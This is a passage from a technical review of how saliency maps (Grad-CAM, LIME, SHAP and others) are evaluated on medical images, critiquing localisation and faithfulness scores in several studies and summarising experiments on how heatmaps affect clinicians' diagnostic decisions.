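| Model | Occlusion map inside the box | Attention map inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | 18.0% | 9.1% |
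| Qwen3-VL | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.5% | 6.6% |

The attention map understates how much MedGemma's answer depended on the marked area, and overstates it for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. LLaVA-RAD hardly used the film, and 99.1 per cent of its answers stayed the same when it received only the text. Occlusion maps are also imperfect because they can miss redundant evidence, but the differences between them and the attention maps are large.

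*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also finds that a model can answer correctly even when its map is poorly placed. In its examples, MedGemma's maps overlapped experts' markings better than did the maps of its general-purpose relative, Gemma 3, but every model highlighted far too much of the lung when the finding was a small nodule.

Training a model on where radiologists look doesn't reliably improve its heatmaps. *CheXthought* (2026) trained one model with records of radiologists' visual attention and another without them. On 300 new films, the average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention was 0.083 for the model trained without the records and −0.004 for the model trained with them. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), however, reports better localisation from a model trained on radiologists'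 eye movements. When asked to locate a finding, the model achieved an average IoU 42 per cent higher than that of general medical models and models trained to match images with text. The results may differ because this model gives the location as its answer, while *CheXthought* measured a heatmap computed afterwards. That would fit the advice to train for location directly.

### What a poor score can mean

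Saporta and colleagues imagine two networks that classify perfectly, one by looking at the disease and the other by relying on a shortcut. They also imagine two saliency methods, only one of which correctly shows what a network uses. A poor localisation score could come from the shortcut network with either method, or from the sound network with the bad method. They call the last case a "nightmare scenario" because a hospital might reject a sound network over a bad map. They acknowledge that their own study could not tell these cases apart.

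The marking can also be too narrow, even when both the network and the map are fine. Radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by the absence of normal lung texture near the ribs, and a network might compare that area with healthy lung elsewhere. A faithful map would then highlight places outside the marking.

For some diseases, the evidence is a relation between structures. Doctors look for glaucoma partly by comparing the width of the cup, a hollow at the head of the optic nerve, with the width of the disc around it. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) applied nine saliency methods to twenty networks trained to detect glaucoma. The areas ranked highest in the maps generally did not match the standard medical criteria and often included the background. The networks may have relied on a shortcut,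 but it is also unclear which pixels a perfect map should highlight when the evidence is a ratio.

### What a good score can mean

A good score is as ambiguous as a poor one. In the study by Arun and colleagues, the average marking scored higher than most saliency methods without using a network, because pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of the film. Any method that tends to highlight the lungs gets some of this advantage, regardless of what the network has learned. XRAI's results show that a method can have the best localisation score in a study and still respond poorly when the network's weights are randomised.

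Localisation scores are also of little use for studying mistakes. If a network reports a finding that isn't there, no expert has outlined it, so there is no IoU or hit rate to compute. Yet these are the cases in which a doctor most needs a warning. Chapagai and colleagues found that between 47 and 66 per cent of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the hospital and the network. They therefore measured the concentration of heat in the chest area compared with an even spread over the film, which can be computed for every map. On the DenseNet, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect findings.

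They then tried to use this concentration to detect errors at new hospitals. Adding it to the network's confidence never raised the AUROC for telling correct findings from wrong ones by more than 0.011. They explain that a confident mistake comes from strong apparent evidence, which usually lies in the chest too. This explanation is convincing for networks like the DenseNet, in which the Grad-CAM map is essentially the class score spread out over the image. A heatmap on the lung is therefore no reason to believe that the finding is real.

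Researchers can test whether a network relies on the area an expert marked without using a heatmap, so a faulty saliency method can't affect the result. They cover the marked area, then a random area of the same size, and compare how much each change weakens the prediction. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays. On films from Vietnam, covering the radiologists' box weakened the answer much more than covering a random area, by 0.568 on the scale of the model's answer scores. On films from the other collection, the difference was only 0.038, too small to distinguish from chance. CheXagent clearly relied on the marked areas in the first collection, but there was no good evidence that it did so in the second.

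## Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP compared on medical images

Several groups have each run Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the same network and medical images, but they rank the methods differently. One of the most detailed comparisons is Costa da Silva's June 2026 study of networks that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. It covers localisation, faithfulness, running time and agreement between methods. It reports enough numbers for readers to check its conclusions, and the numbers don't support some of them.

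### Five methods on lymph node tissue

The images come from PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 220,026 patches cut from microscope slides, each 96 × 96 pixels. Three convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB3) classified each patch by whether it contained tumour. Costa da Silva explained their predictions with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, DeepSHAP and two forms of LIME. Grid LIME, described earlier, adds up the maps from seven square grids. Averaged LIME takes the mean of three maps, each made with a different segmentation algorithm.

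In the table, IoU measures overlap with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 patches for EfficientNetB3, the most accurate network. The three removal scores (AOPC, insertion and deletion) are averages over all the networks. Higher is better for every score except deletion.

| Method | IoU | AOPC | Insertion area | Deletion area | Seconds per patch | Needs the network's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
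| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.06 | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 14.2 | Yes |
| Grid LIME | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 8.3 | No |
| Averaged LIME | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 31.7 | No |

Grad-CAM++ had the best localisation and DeepSHAP the best removal scores. Grad-CAM came last on everything except speed. The localisation ranking was the same on all three networks and, on EfficientNetB3, did not change when fixed thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 replaced Otsu's method.

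Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine use, DeepSHAP for patches where the network is unsure, and grid LIME for audits and for talking to patients. The last recommendation is surprising because averaged LIME beat grid LIME on every measure except speed. Costa da Silva, who helped to invent grid LIME, prefers it because it is 3.8 times faster and needs no tuning, although its seven grid sizes and black fill still had to be chosen. The speed is hard to explain, since seven grids should take longer than three segmentations if each gets the same number of altered copies. The study reports a total of 10,000 copies per image but not how they were divided.

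### Checking the localisation scores

An IoU of 0.52 is hard to judge without a simple baseline. A map that coloured the whole patch would have an IoU equal to the share of the patch that is tumour. If tumour fills more than 52 per cent of the average outlined patch, this uninformative map would beat Grad-CAM++. Costa da Silva doesn't report the share, but it may be large, because lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, which enlarges the highlighted region, raised the IoU of every method (from 0.44 to 0.56 for Grad-CAM++).

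Grad-CAM++ may have won for a similar reason. Costa da Silva credits the fact that it weights each location separately, which should help with small, scattered areas of tumour. That can't be the reason in ResNet50 if the network has its usual final layers, because every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient. In that case, Grad-CAM++ only changes how much weight each feature map gets. It drops the maps that count against tumour and evens out the weights of the rest, which probably makes the heatmap highlight a wider area and so raises the IoU on patches that are mostly tumour.

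The labels cause another difficulty. PatchCamelyon counts a patch as positive only if there is tumour in its central square, which is 32 pixels wide and covers a ninth of the patch. A network could therefore learn to rely mainly on the centre, and a faithful map would highlight mainly that area. On a patch full of tumour, a map that highlighted exactly the central square would have an IoU of 0.11.

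DeepSHAP may have placed third for localisation partly because Costa da Silva used the absolute values of its scores. Its highlighted regions could therefore include evidence against tumour, which the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps leave out.

The localisation scores also leave out every patch that the network got wrong and every map in which less than 5 per cent of the pixels passed the threshold. They therefore don't penalise a method that often produces nearly blank maps. Although the study recommends DeepSHAP for uncertain patches, it doesn't report separate results for them.

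### Checking the statistics

The significance tests are inconsistent with the other reported numbers. According to Costa da Silva, the IoU of Grad-CAM++ on EfficientNetB3 was not significantly higher than that of averaged LIME (p = 0.09) or DeepSHAP (p = 0.12). Yet the 95 per cent confidence intervals for Grad-CAM++ (0.515 to 0.525) and DeepSHAP (0.453 to 0.467) are far from overlapping. Given the reported spread and 2,847 patches, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.006, so a difference of 0.06 is at least ten standard errors.

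The study used the Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of means, and the two can disagree when the data are very skewed. But the p-value for Grad-CAM++ against grid LIME also looks wrong. With an effect size of 0.31 in favor of Grad-CAM++, a test on 2,847 patches would give a p-value far smaller than the reported 0.002. A test on one or two hundred patches would give roughly 0.002, so perhaps the tests used only a sample. Patches from the same slide also resemble one another, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The order of the top three methods is best treated as unsettled, but Grad-CAM's last place looks reliable for this dataset.

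Costa da Silva also reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy (AUROC) and the IoU of its maps, over 15 combinations of method and network. Costa da Silva concludes that better classifiers produce better-placed explanations and that the networks have learned real signs of disease. However, recalculating the correlation from the study's table gives about 0.50. The 15 values also come from only three networks, which would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six.

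DeepSHAP's lead in faithfulness is more consistent, but the study doesn't test whether it is significant or report the score of a random ranking. AOPC and the deletion area measure nearly the same thing, so leading on both is not much stronger evidence than leading on one. Costa da Silva attributes the lead to the axioms behind Shapley values. But the axioms don't guarantee that removing the top-ranked pixels will lower the output fastest, and DeepSHAP only approximates exact Shapley values.

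All of this evidence comes from one kind of tissue at one magnification, from two Dutch hospitals. Laboratories stain their slides differently, and Costa da Silva acknowledges that this could change the maps even when the tissue looks the same. The study also describes grid LIME as robust but does not test its stability.

### Brain tumours on MRI

Grad-CAM, which came last in the lymph node study, came first on one of two measures in a study of brain scans. *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* (Alelyani, Alamri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with LIME and SHAP on a network that classifies scans as healthy or as one of three types of tumour. Grad-CAM had the highest "focus ratio", a measure of how concentrated the heat is, at 0.678, compared with 0.526 for SHAP and 0.510 for LIME. Deleting the highlighted areas reduced the network's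 output most for LIME, by 0.581, followed by SHAP at 0.554 and Grad-CAM at 0.550.

Alelyani and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM, which is also part of the system they propose, offers the best balance. They interpret the focus ratio as concentration on the tumour, but their description of the data mentions no tumour outlines, so it is unclear how they would have measured that. Each average has a sample size of only 24 and no measure of spread. A gap of 0.03 in the deletion scores could easily be noise, so this study doesn't show that any of the three methods is more faithful than the others.

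*MRxaI*, the 2023 study by Blake and colleagues, did have a radiologist's outlines. It used 1,252 slices on which a network had correctly detected a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here $A$ is the highlighted region and $B$ is the outline, as in the formula for IoU. Dice is always at least as high as IoU. Grad-CAM scored 0.33, the partition version of SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE 0.10. The highest score was 0.42, for ReX, a method from the researchers' own group that searches for a small part of the image that is enough for the same diagnosis. The order of LIME and Grad-CAM was reversed in the lymph node study, where averaged LIME had a Dice coefficient of 0.62 and Grad-CAM 0.49.

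Blake and colleagues' method of turning heatmaps into regions may have helped ReX. For Grad-CAM, SHAP and RISE, they added pixels from the top of the ranking until those pixels alone made the network report a tumour. ReX builds its own regions in much the same way. The network also reported tumours readily, including in 77 per cent of the masked images that RISE produced. A few pixels in the wrong place could therefore be enough to make it report a tumour, in which case a poor score would partly reflect the network rather than the explanation method.

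Blake and colleagues' analysis of individual failures is more useful than the ranking. LIME's default segmentation produced about 40 patches per slice, most larger than the relevant anatomy and unrelated to it. SHAP's region averaged 12 separate pieces, and a doctor would have to check each one. For some scans, SHAP returned a map of zeros because none of its altered images changed the network's prediction. Changing the size of the blur that hides each region could produce different maps, or empty ones, and they found no single size that worked best.

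### Mammograms, CT scans and breast tissue

Balve and Hendrix also judged Grad-CAM better than LIME and KernelSHAP on mammograms. Its heatmaps seemed to them to match the shape of the abnormality, while the other two methods covered only part of it. But they compared the heatmaps by eye, without measuring overlap, and admit that their judgement may be biased. They had only 48 test images, and the network missed more than half of the cancers.

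How the images were prepared matters even more. Balve and Hendrix used the dataset's coordinates to crop each abnormal mammogram around its lesion, so the lesion should be near the middle of every crop. Any method that tends to highlight a smooth blob in the middle will therefore look accurate. If crop size depended on lesion size, as their description suggests, enlarging all the crops to the same size would have magnified small lesions more. A network could use differences in magnification to separate normal from abnormal images. Their network was in fact very good at recognising normal tissue and poor at telling benign from malignant lesions, though the second task is also harder.

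Their finding that LIME varies more between runs than KernelSHAP is easier to accept. Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, tested another kind of stability by measuring the largest change in an explanation when the image changes slightly. SHAP, which has the better reputation for stability, was steadier than LIME on CT scans of patients with COVID-19 (0.37 against 0.48, where lower is better) but slightly less steady on eye images from patients tested for glaucoma (0.41 against 0.39).

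LIME was more faithful than SHAP in both collections. To test whether the regions each method marked as important were sufficient for the prediction, Yang and colleagues kept only those regions and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For CT, they kept 30 of 100 patches, and the probability fell by 36.4 percentage points with LIME and 48.1 with SHAP. For the eye images, it fell by 12.0 and 15.1 points. This is the reverse of the lymph node result, but the tests differ. The closest measure in the lymph node study is the insertion area. Yang and colleagues also don't say which version of SHAP they used.

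*SMILE* mainly argues for the researchers' own method, a network that learns to select the most informative patches and base its diagnosis on them. The method had the best score in every column, with a fall of 30.2 points on CT. The comparison favours it because LIME and SHAP were explaining a different network, which had never been trained to work from partial scans. The size of the fall is also odd, because if the network really used only the patches it selected, removing the others should change almost nothing.

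In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) wanted a pathologist to grade explanations of networks that predict a cancer's genetic subtype from images of breast tissue. They considered only LIME's maps good enough to show to the pathologist. SHAP's scores were sparse and scattered over both the tissue and the empty background, and Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside the tissue.

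This choice was based on plausibility and may have discarded the more faithful maps. In four experiments, the networks were right between 33 and 43 per cent of the time. Almost half of the images belonged to one subtype, Luminal A, so always answering "Luminal A" would probably have done better. A faithful map of such a network could well be scattered or lie outside the tissue. LIME shows whole superpixels, so its maps look tidy even when the coefficients are mostly noise. But when three networks of equal accuracy classified the same image, LIME's highlighted areas lay mostly outside the tissue for two of them. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues recognise that the maps may be poor because the networks are. They still used the pathologist's grades to choose between networks, which favours networks whose maps look right.

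### Why the rankings conflict

"SHAP" refers to a different procedure in almost every study, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the others. The lymph node study used DeepSHAP, the mammography study used KernelSHAP, and *MRxaI* used the partition explainer with a blur. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) used GradientSHAP with 50 training images.

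The number of samples differs just as widely. That brain tumour benchmark used 300 altered copies of each image for LIME, *MRxaI* used 2,000 and the lymph node study used 10,000. With the same superpixels, LIME's random error would be almost six times larger with 300 copies than with 10,000, so a poor result with 300 may just mean that the researchers used too few copies.

Fill and segmentation can matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. LIME's default fill barely alters a smooth patch of brain, whereas the black fill in the lymph node study greatly changes pale tissue. Costa da Silva found that even with a black fill, LIME gave low scores on patches that were entirely tumour, where hiding one part leaves plenty of evidence in the rest. Grad-CAM++ and DeepSHAP kept higher scores on these patches. This makes sense for DeepSHAP, which compares the whole patch with healthy tissue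 and has to distribute the entire difference.

Grad-CAM depends on the network more than the other methods do, because the network determines the size of its grid. If the lymph node patches entered ResNet50 at their original size, its last feature maps had only 3 by 3 cells, each covering an area of tissue about 31 micrometres across, which is wider than most single nuclei. Costa da Silva reports that all the methods highlighted areas with enlarged, irregular nuclei, a recognised sign of cancer. At that resolution, Grad-CAM could at best have highlighted a neighbourhood that contained such nuclei, and it couldn't have shown that the network responded to their shape. Blake and colleagues cite an even coarser example from three-dimensional brain MRI, where a grid of 3 by 3 by 3 cells covered a scan of 120 by 120 by 120 voxels.

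Finally, a paper's conclusion about the same maps can depend on which metric it reports. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a study of brain MRI and chest X-rays, the maps looked sensible by eye, and two methods, ScoreCAM and XRAI, did well on a test that measures the network's accuracy as parts of the image are restored. On a companion test that tracks the network's probability instead, random masks sometimes beat established methods.

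### Agreement between methods

Researchers often run several methods and are more confident in an explanation when the maps agree. *BrainFusionNet* (2026), for example, treats agreement between LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM as a sign that an explanation is reliable. Costa da Silva proposes showing pathologists "high-confidence" zones that at least two of three methods highlight. In the lymph node study, the Dice coefficient was 0.71 between Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME, 0.68 between Grad-CAM++ and DeepSHAP, and 0.67 between averaged LIME and DeepSHAP. The lowest was 0.52, between Grad-CAM and grid LIME.

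These Dice coefficients should also be compared with chance. If two unrelated maps each colour a random half of a patch, their Dice coefficient is about 0.5, and if each colours 60 per cent, it is about 0.6. The study doesn't report how much of the patch the maps coloured. If they covered about half, a Dice coefficient of 0.52 is no better than chance, and 0.71 is moderately better.

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared only the highest-scoring pixels of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays and found consistently low overlap. All three methods also often missed the areas that radiologists had marked. Comparing a small number of top pixels is a stricter test than comparing large regions, which probably explains part of the difference from the lymph node study. It is also closer to how people use a heatmap, since they look at the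 hottest spot.

Disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement. Blake and colleagues argue that when methods give conflicting maps of the same network, the conflict must come from the methods. That is right, but the methods may be measuring different things, so none of them is necessarily faulty. Agreement is weaker evidence because the maps can share a cause unrelated to the network's reasoning, such as a bright lesion that every method tends to highlight. Two methods could also agree perfectly on a hospital's marker. Such a map would be faithful to the network, but showing it to a doctor as a high-confidence sign of disease would be a serious mistake.

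### Running time and access

Some methods are too slow to explain whole slides. Costa da Silva estimates that a lymph node slide contains 10,000 to 50,000 patches. Explaining all of them on one graphics processor would take 10 to 50 minutes with Grad-CAM++, 23 to 115 hours with grid LIME, 39 to 197 hours with DeepSHAP and 88 to 440 hours with averaged LIME. Explaining only the suspicious patches would be much faster, since DeepSHAP, at 14.2 seconds per patch, could explain 200 of them in about 47 minutes.

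These speeds matter less in some settings than in others. Blake and colleagues point out that a surgeon needs an answer within seconds during an operation, while a screening programme can wait hours or even weeks.

SHAP can be faster than LIME. On the mammograms, Balve and Hendrix measured 50.5 seconds per image for LIME, 4.48 for KernelSHAP and 0.29 for Grad-CAM. LIME and KernelSHAP both spend most of their time running the network on altered copies of the image, so the difference in speed depends largely on how many copies the user asks for. Timings from different studies are comparable only if the studies report that number, the hardware and the network.

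Slow methods also tend to be tested on fewer images. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* had expert outlines for 165 test images, and evaluated Grad-CAM on all of them, Integrated Gradients on 40 and LIME on 20. If a method's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the tumour in half of the images tested, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points with 20 images and 8 with 165.

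Access to the model can determine the choice of method before speed becomes a consideration. A hospital that buys a product without access to the model's internals can't use Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP. Blake and colleagues note that even academic groups may be reluctant to share their models. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and the partition explainer still work without this access, but they work best when the product outputs a probability. If it returns only "tumour" or "no tumour", most alterations to the image won't change the output, so each run provides very little information.

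### Heatmaps that nobody tested

Most medical papers that show heatmaps don't make comparisons like these. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies published between 2020 and 2025, ten of them on imaging. SHAP appeared in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Many of the imaging studies showed plausible-looking heatmaps, sometimes with informal comments from clinicians, but did not systematically test their faithfulness or stability.

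*Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 imaging studies and found much the same. In most of them, no radiologist or other expert had evaluated the heatmaps, and only one study focused on how clinicians judged the explanations. Both reviews are small, and neither gives an exact share of untested heatmaps. *StoneXAI-Net*, a paper on kidney stones in CT scans, describes the explanations in its field as "demonstrated rather than assessed".

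When papers do check their heatmaps, they often test whether the maps look plausible to experts, but describe this as a test of correctness. *BrainFusionNet* defines a correct explanation as one that highlights tumour regions in line with expert knowledge. If a network relies on a shortcut rather than the tumour, this definition counts a faithful map as incorrect and can count a misleading one as correct.

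Better practice would not take much more work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses Grad-CAM name the layer, run a randomisation test, measure insertion and deletion, and check that the maps are stable across hospitals. For SmoothGrad, it recommends reporting the noise level and the number of noisy copies. For LIME and SHAP, readers likewise need to know the version, the segmentation, the fill or background images, the number of altered copies, and how much the map changes when the method is rerun. Without those details, nobody can reproduce the map or tell what it measures.

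### Matching the method to the question

Grad-CAM and related methods are a reasonable choice for quickly seeing where a convolutional network finds evidence for a diagnosis, provided that the user has access to the network and the lesion is larger than a cell of the grid. HiResCAM has a stronger theoretical basis than Grad-CAM in networks that end in a single fully connected layer. Grad-CAM++ did clearly better than Grad-CAM on lymph node tissue, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* sensibly advises comparing the two on the user's own network. If the user also needs evidence against the diagnosis, plain CAM keeps it. In the prostate study by Krebs and colleagues, a pathologist found that CAM and HiResCAM maps both highlighted patterns typical of cancer, but only the CAM maps also highlighted patterns typical of healthy tissue.

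SHAP works well for comparing an image with a meaningful reference, such as healthy tissue. Its scores also show whether a feature raised or lowered the network's output, unless the user discards their signs. SHAP is the more natural choice when the network uses named variables, such as age and tumour grade, alongside the scan.

LIME is mainly useful when the user can see only the network's outputs and can define meaningful regions, such as the lobes of a lung or a marker in the corner of a film. Its default superpixels are a poor starting point for most scans. KernelSHAP can use the same regions and guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline, so running both is worthwhile. If their scores differ a lot, the network probably responds to combinations of regions, or the methods need more perturbed copies of the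 image.

Some questions are better answered by a direct experiment than by a map. To find out whether a diagnosis depends on a chest tube, a developer can edit the tube out of the image and run the network again, which takes one or two runs instead of thousands.

For other questions, none of these methods is suitable. To find exactly where a tumour is, a doctor needs a network trained to outline tumours. A heatmap can't show whether the network relies on the sharpness or exposure of the whole image, what it recognised within a region, or whether the diagnosis is correct.

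## Effects on clinicians' decisions

A heatmap that passes every technical test can still leave a doctor's diagnosis unchanged or make it worse, so its effect must be tested with doctors. Most researchers who do this ask doctors what they think of the explanation. Fewer record what doctors decide after seeing it, and those who do report less encouraging results.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary, a systematic review of 51 studies published up to November 2025. In 37 studies, the explanations were feature attributions, most often Grad-CAM heatmaps. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk, regardless of design. The table shows their count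 of results from studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Question | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do clinicians understand the explanation? | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Do they trust the AI more? | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Do they find the explanation useful? | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Do they make better decisions? | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Does it protect them from the AI's mistakes? | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

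The evidence that explanations improve clinicians' decisions is weaker than it looks. The studies could compare clinicians who had an explanation with those who had only the AI's answer or with those who had no AI. In the second case, any improvement may come from the answer rather than the explanation. In one of the positive results that Ud Din and colleagues single out, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, but the AI's answer alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 percentage points.

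### What clinicians say

Clinicians generally welcome explanations, but the evidence on whether explanations increase their trust in AI is mixed. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, four of seven imaging studies linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of what health professionals want, found that they care more about why the AI reached a particular result than about how it works overall. Heatmaps suit that preference, but clinicians can easily miss some of a model's shortcuts when they look at one map at a time.

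Higher trust is an improvement only if the AI is accurate, because a doctor who comes to trust a faulty model will make more mistakes. A trust rating therefore means little without a record of when the model was right. Clinicians' reports of their own understanding are also unreliable. In one of the eight studies at low risk of bias, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of AI output and often thought they understood them better than they did.

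Some surgeons find saliency maps of little use. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons about an AI that outlines important structures during pituitary surgery. Each surgeon saw the same still image with five different additions to the outlines, in random order, and rated each one on a five-point satisfaction scale.

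| Addition to the outlines | Mean satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Map of how certain the AI is at each place | 4.18 |
| Certainty as a percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for how similar the scene is to the training images | 3.80 |
| The most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons rated both displays of certainty significantly higher than the saliency map, whose ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other two options. When they ranked the options, neither the saliency map nor the similar images did significantly better than the outlines alone. One surgeon objected that a saliency map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident". Another pointed out that the map emphasised the most obvious boundaries, while the dangerous areas in surgery are the less distinct ones next to them.

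These opinions are about mock-ups, which Khan and colleagues drew themselves instead of computing them from the model. The study also did not measure the surgeons' decisions. A certainty display could mislead surgeons just as badly as a heatmap if the model is confident and wrong. Several surgeons were also unsure how to act on the numbers, and one asked whether 75 per cent was certain enough to drill next to the carotid artery.

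### A randomised test with biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, one of the largest on how clinicians use heatmaps. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

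The participants first assessed two patients without AI, with 73.0 per cent accuracy, and then six with AI predictions. The researchers had randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased model. For example, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

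The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps might have undone almost two thirds of the harm or made it slightly worse. They were not an adequate safeguard in this experiment, because clinicians who saw them were still about 9 points less accurate than they had been without any AI. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model are also uncertain, since the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

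The age-biased model's fault should have been easy to spot, because its heatmaps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, and left the lungs mostly blank. In a published example, the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs and the patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Subtler faults would be even harder to notice from a heatmap.

Jabbour believes clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Someone who sees a heatmap highlight a collarbone may conclude that the model is unsound, or that the heatmap is slightly off and can be ignored. The second conclusion is quite reasonable given the earlier evidence on localisation. The participants were also not radiologists, who might notice more quickly that the highlighted area was in the wrong place.

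### When heatmaps improved accuracy

The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from a preregistered experiment with 113 American radiologists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked them to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. All the radiologists saw the AI's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, so any difference between the groups should come from the heatmap.

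The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on films with lesions and on films without them. It was 79.1 per cent without heatmaps and 83.8 per cent with them, a gain of 4.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The AI alone scored 82.2 per cent. Radiologists who saw heatmaps took no longer over each film.

Both groups of radiologists correctly identified 90.4 per cent of the films that had a lesion, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists reported a lesion on about 32 per cent of the lesion-free films without heatmaps and 23 per cent with them, as calculated from the balanced accuracy. This reduction is valuable because each false alarm can send a healthy person for a CT scan.

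In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heatmaps accepted 82.1 per cent of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 per cent without. But they rejected only 50.8 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent without. The researchers had expected heatmaps to increase both rates. The simplest explanation is that heatmaps made radiologists agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The evidence on wrong predictions is weak, however, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 films.

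Agreeing with the AI more often improves decisions when the AI is usually right. If the same rates held elsewhere, heatmaps would raise the share of correct decisions for any model that is right more than about 42 per cent of the time. However, there is no reason to expect the rates to hold for every model, and the calculation treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

In a companion experiment, 48 factory workers inspected pictures of circuit boards. With heatmaps, their balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points, and they rejected 96.9 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 per cent without. A worker can probably tell at once whether a highlighted component is missing or faulty, whereas a faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous even after a radiologist studies it closely. This suggests that heatmaps help people catch an AI's mistakes mainly when the highlighted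 area is easy to check.

### What a heatmap adds to the AI's answer

Other studies that test the heatmap separately from the AI's prediction have found smaller effects, or none. In one that Ud Din and colleagues rate at low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent after they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent after they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain after the map was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, it was about seven more correct answers out of 875. The map always came last, so the surgeons also got another look at the scan. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31 per cent got worse.

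A study of 16 orthopaedists found that adding coloured saliency maps to an AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using three increasingly detailed explanations: the AI's confidence, a map of the tumour's location, and a more elaborate map with its own confidence values. The clinicians found the more detailed explanations harder to understand and were less accurate with them than with the simplest one.

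Heatmaps appear much more useful in studies that don't separate their effect from that of the model's answer. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they took about 25 per cent less time. This drop from roughly 30 errors to one may well show that the whole system is useful.

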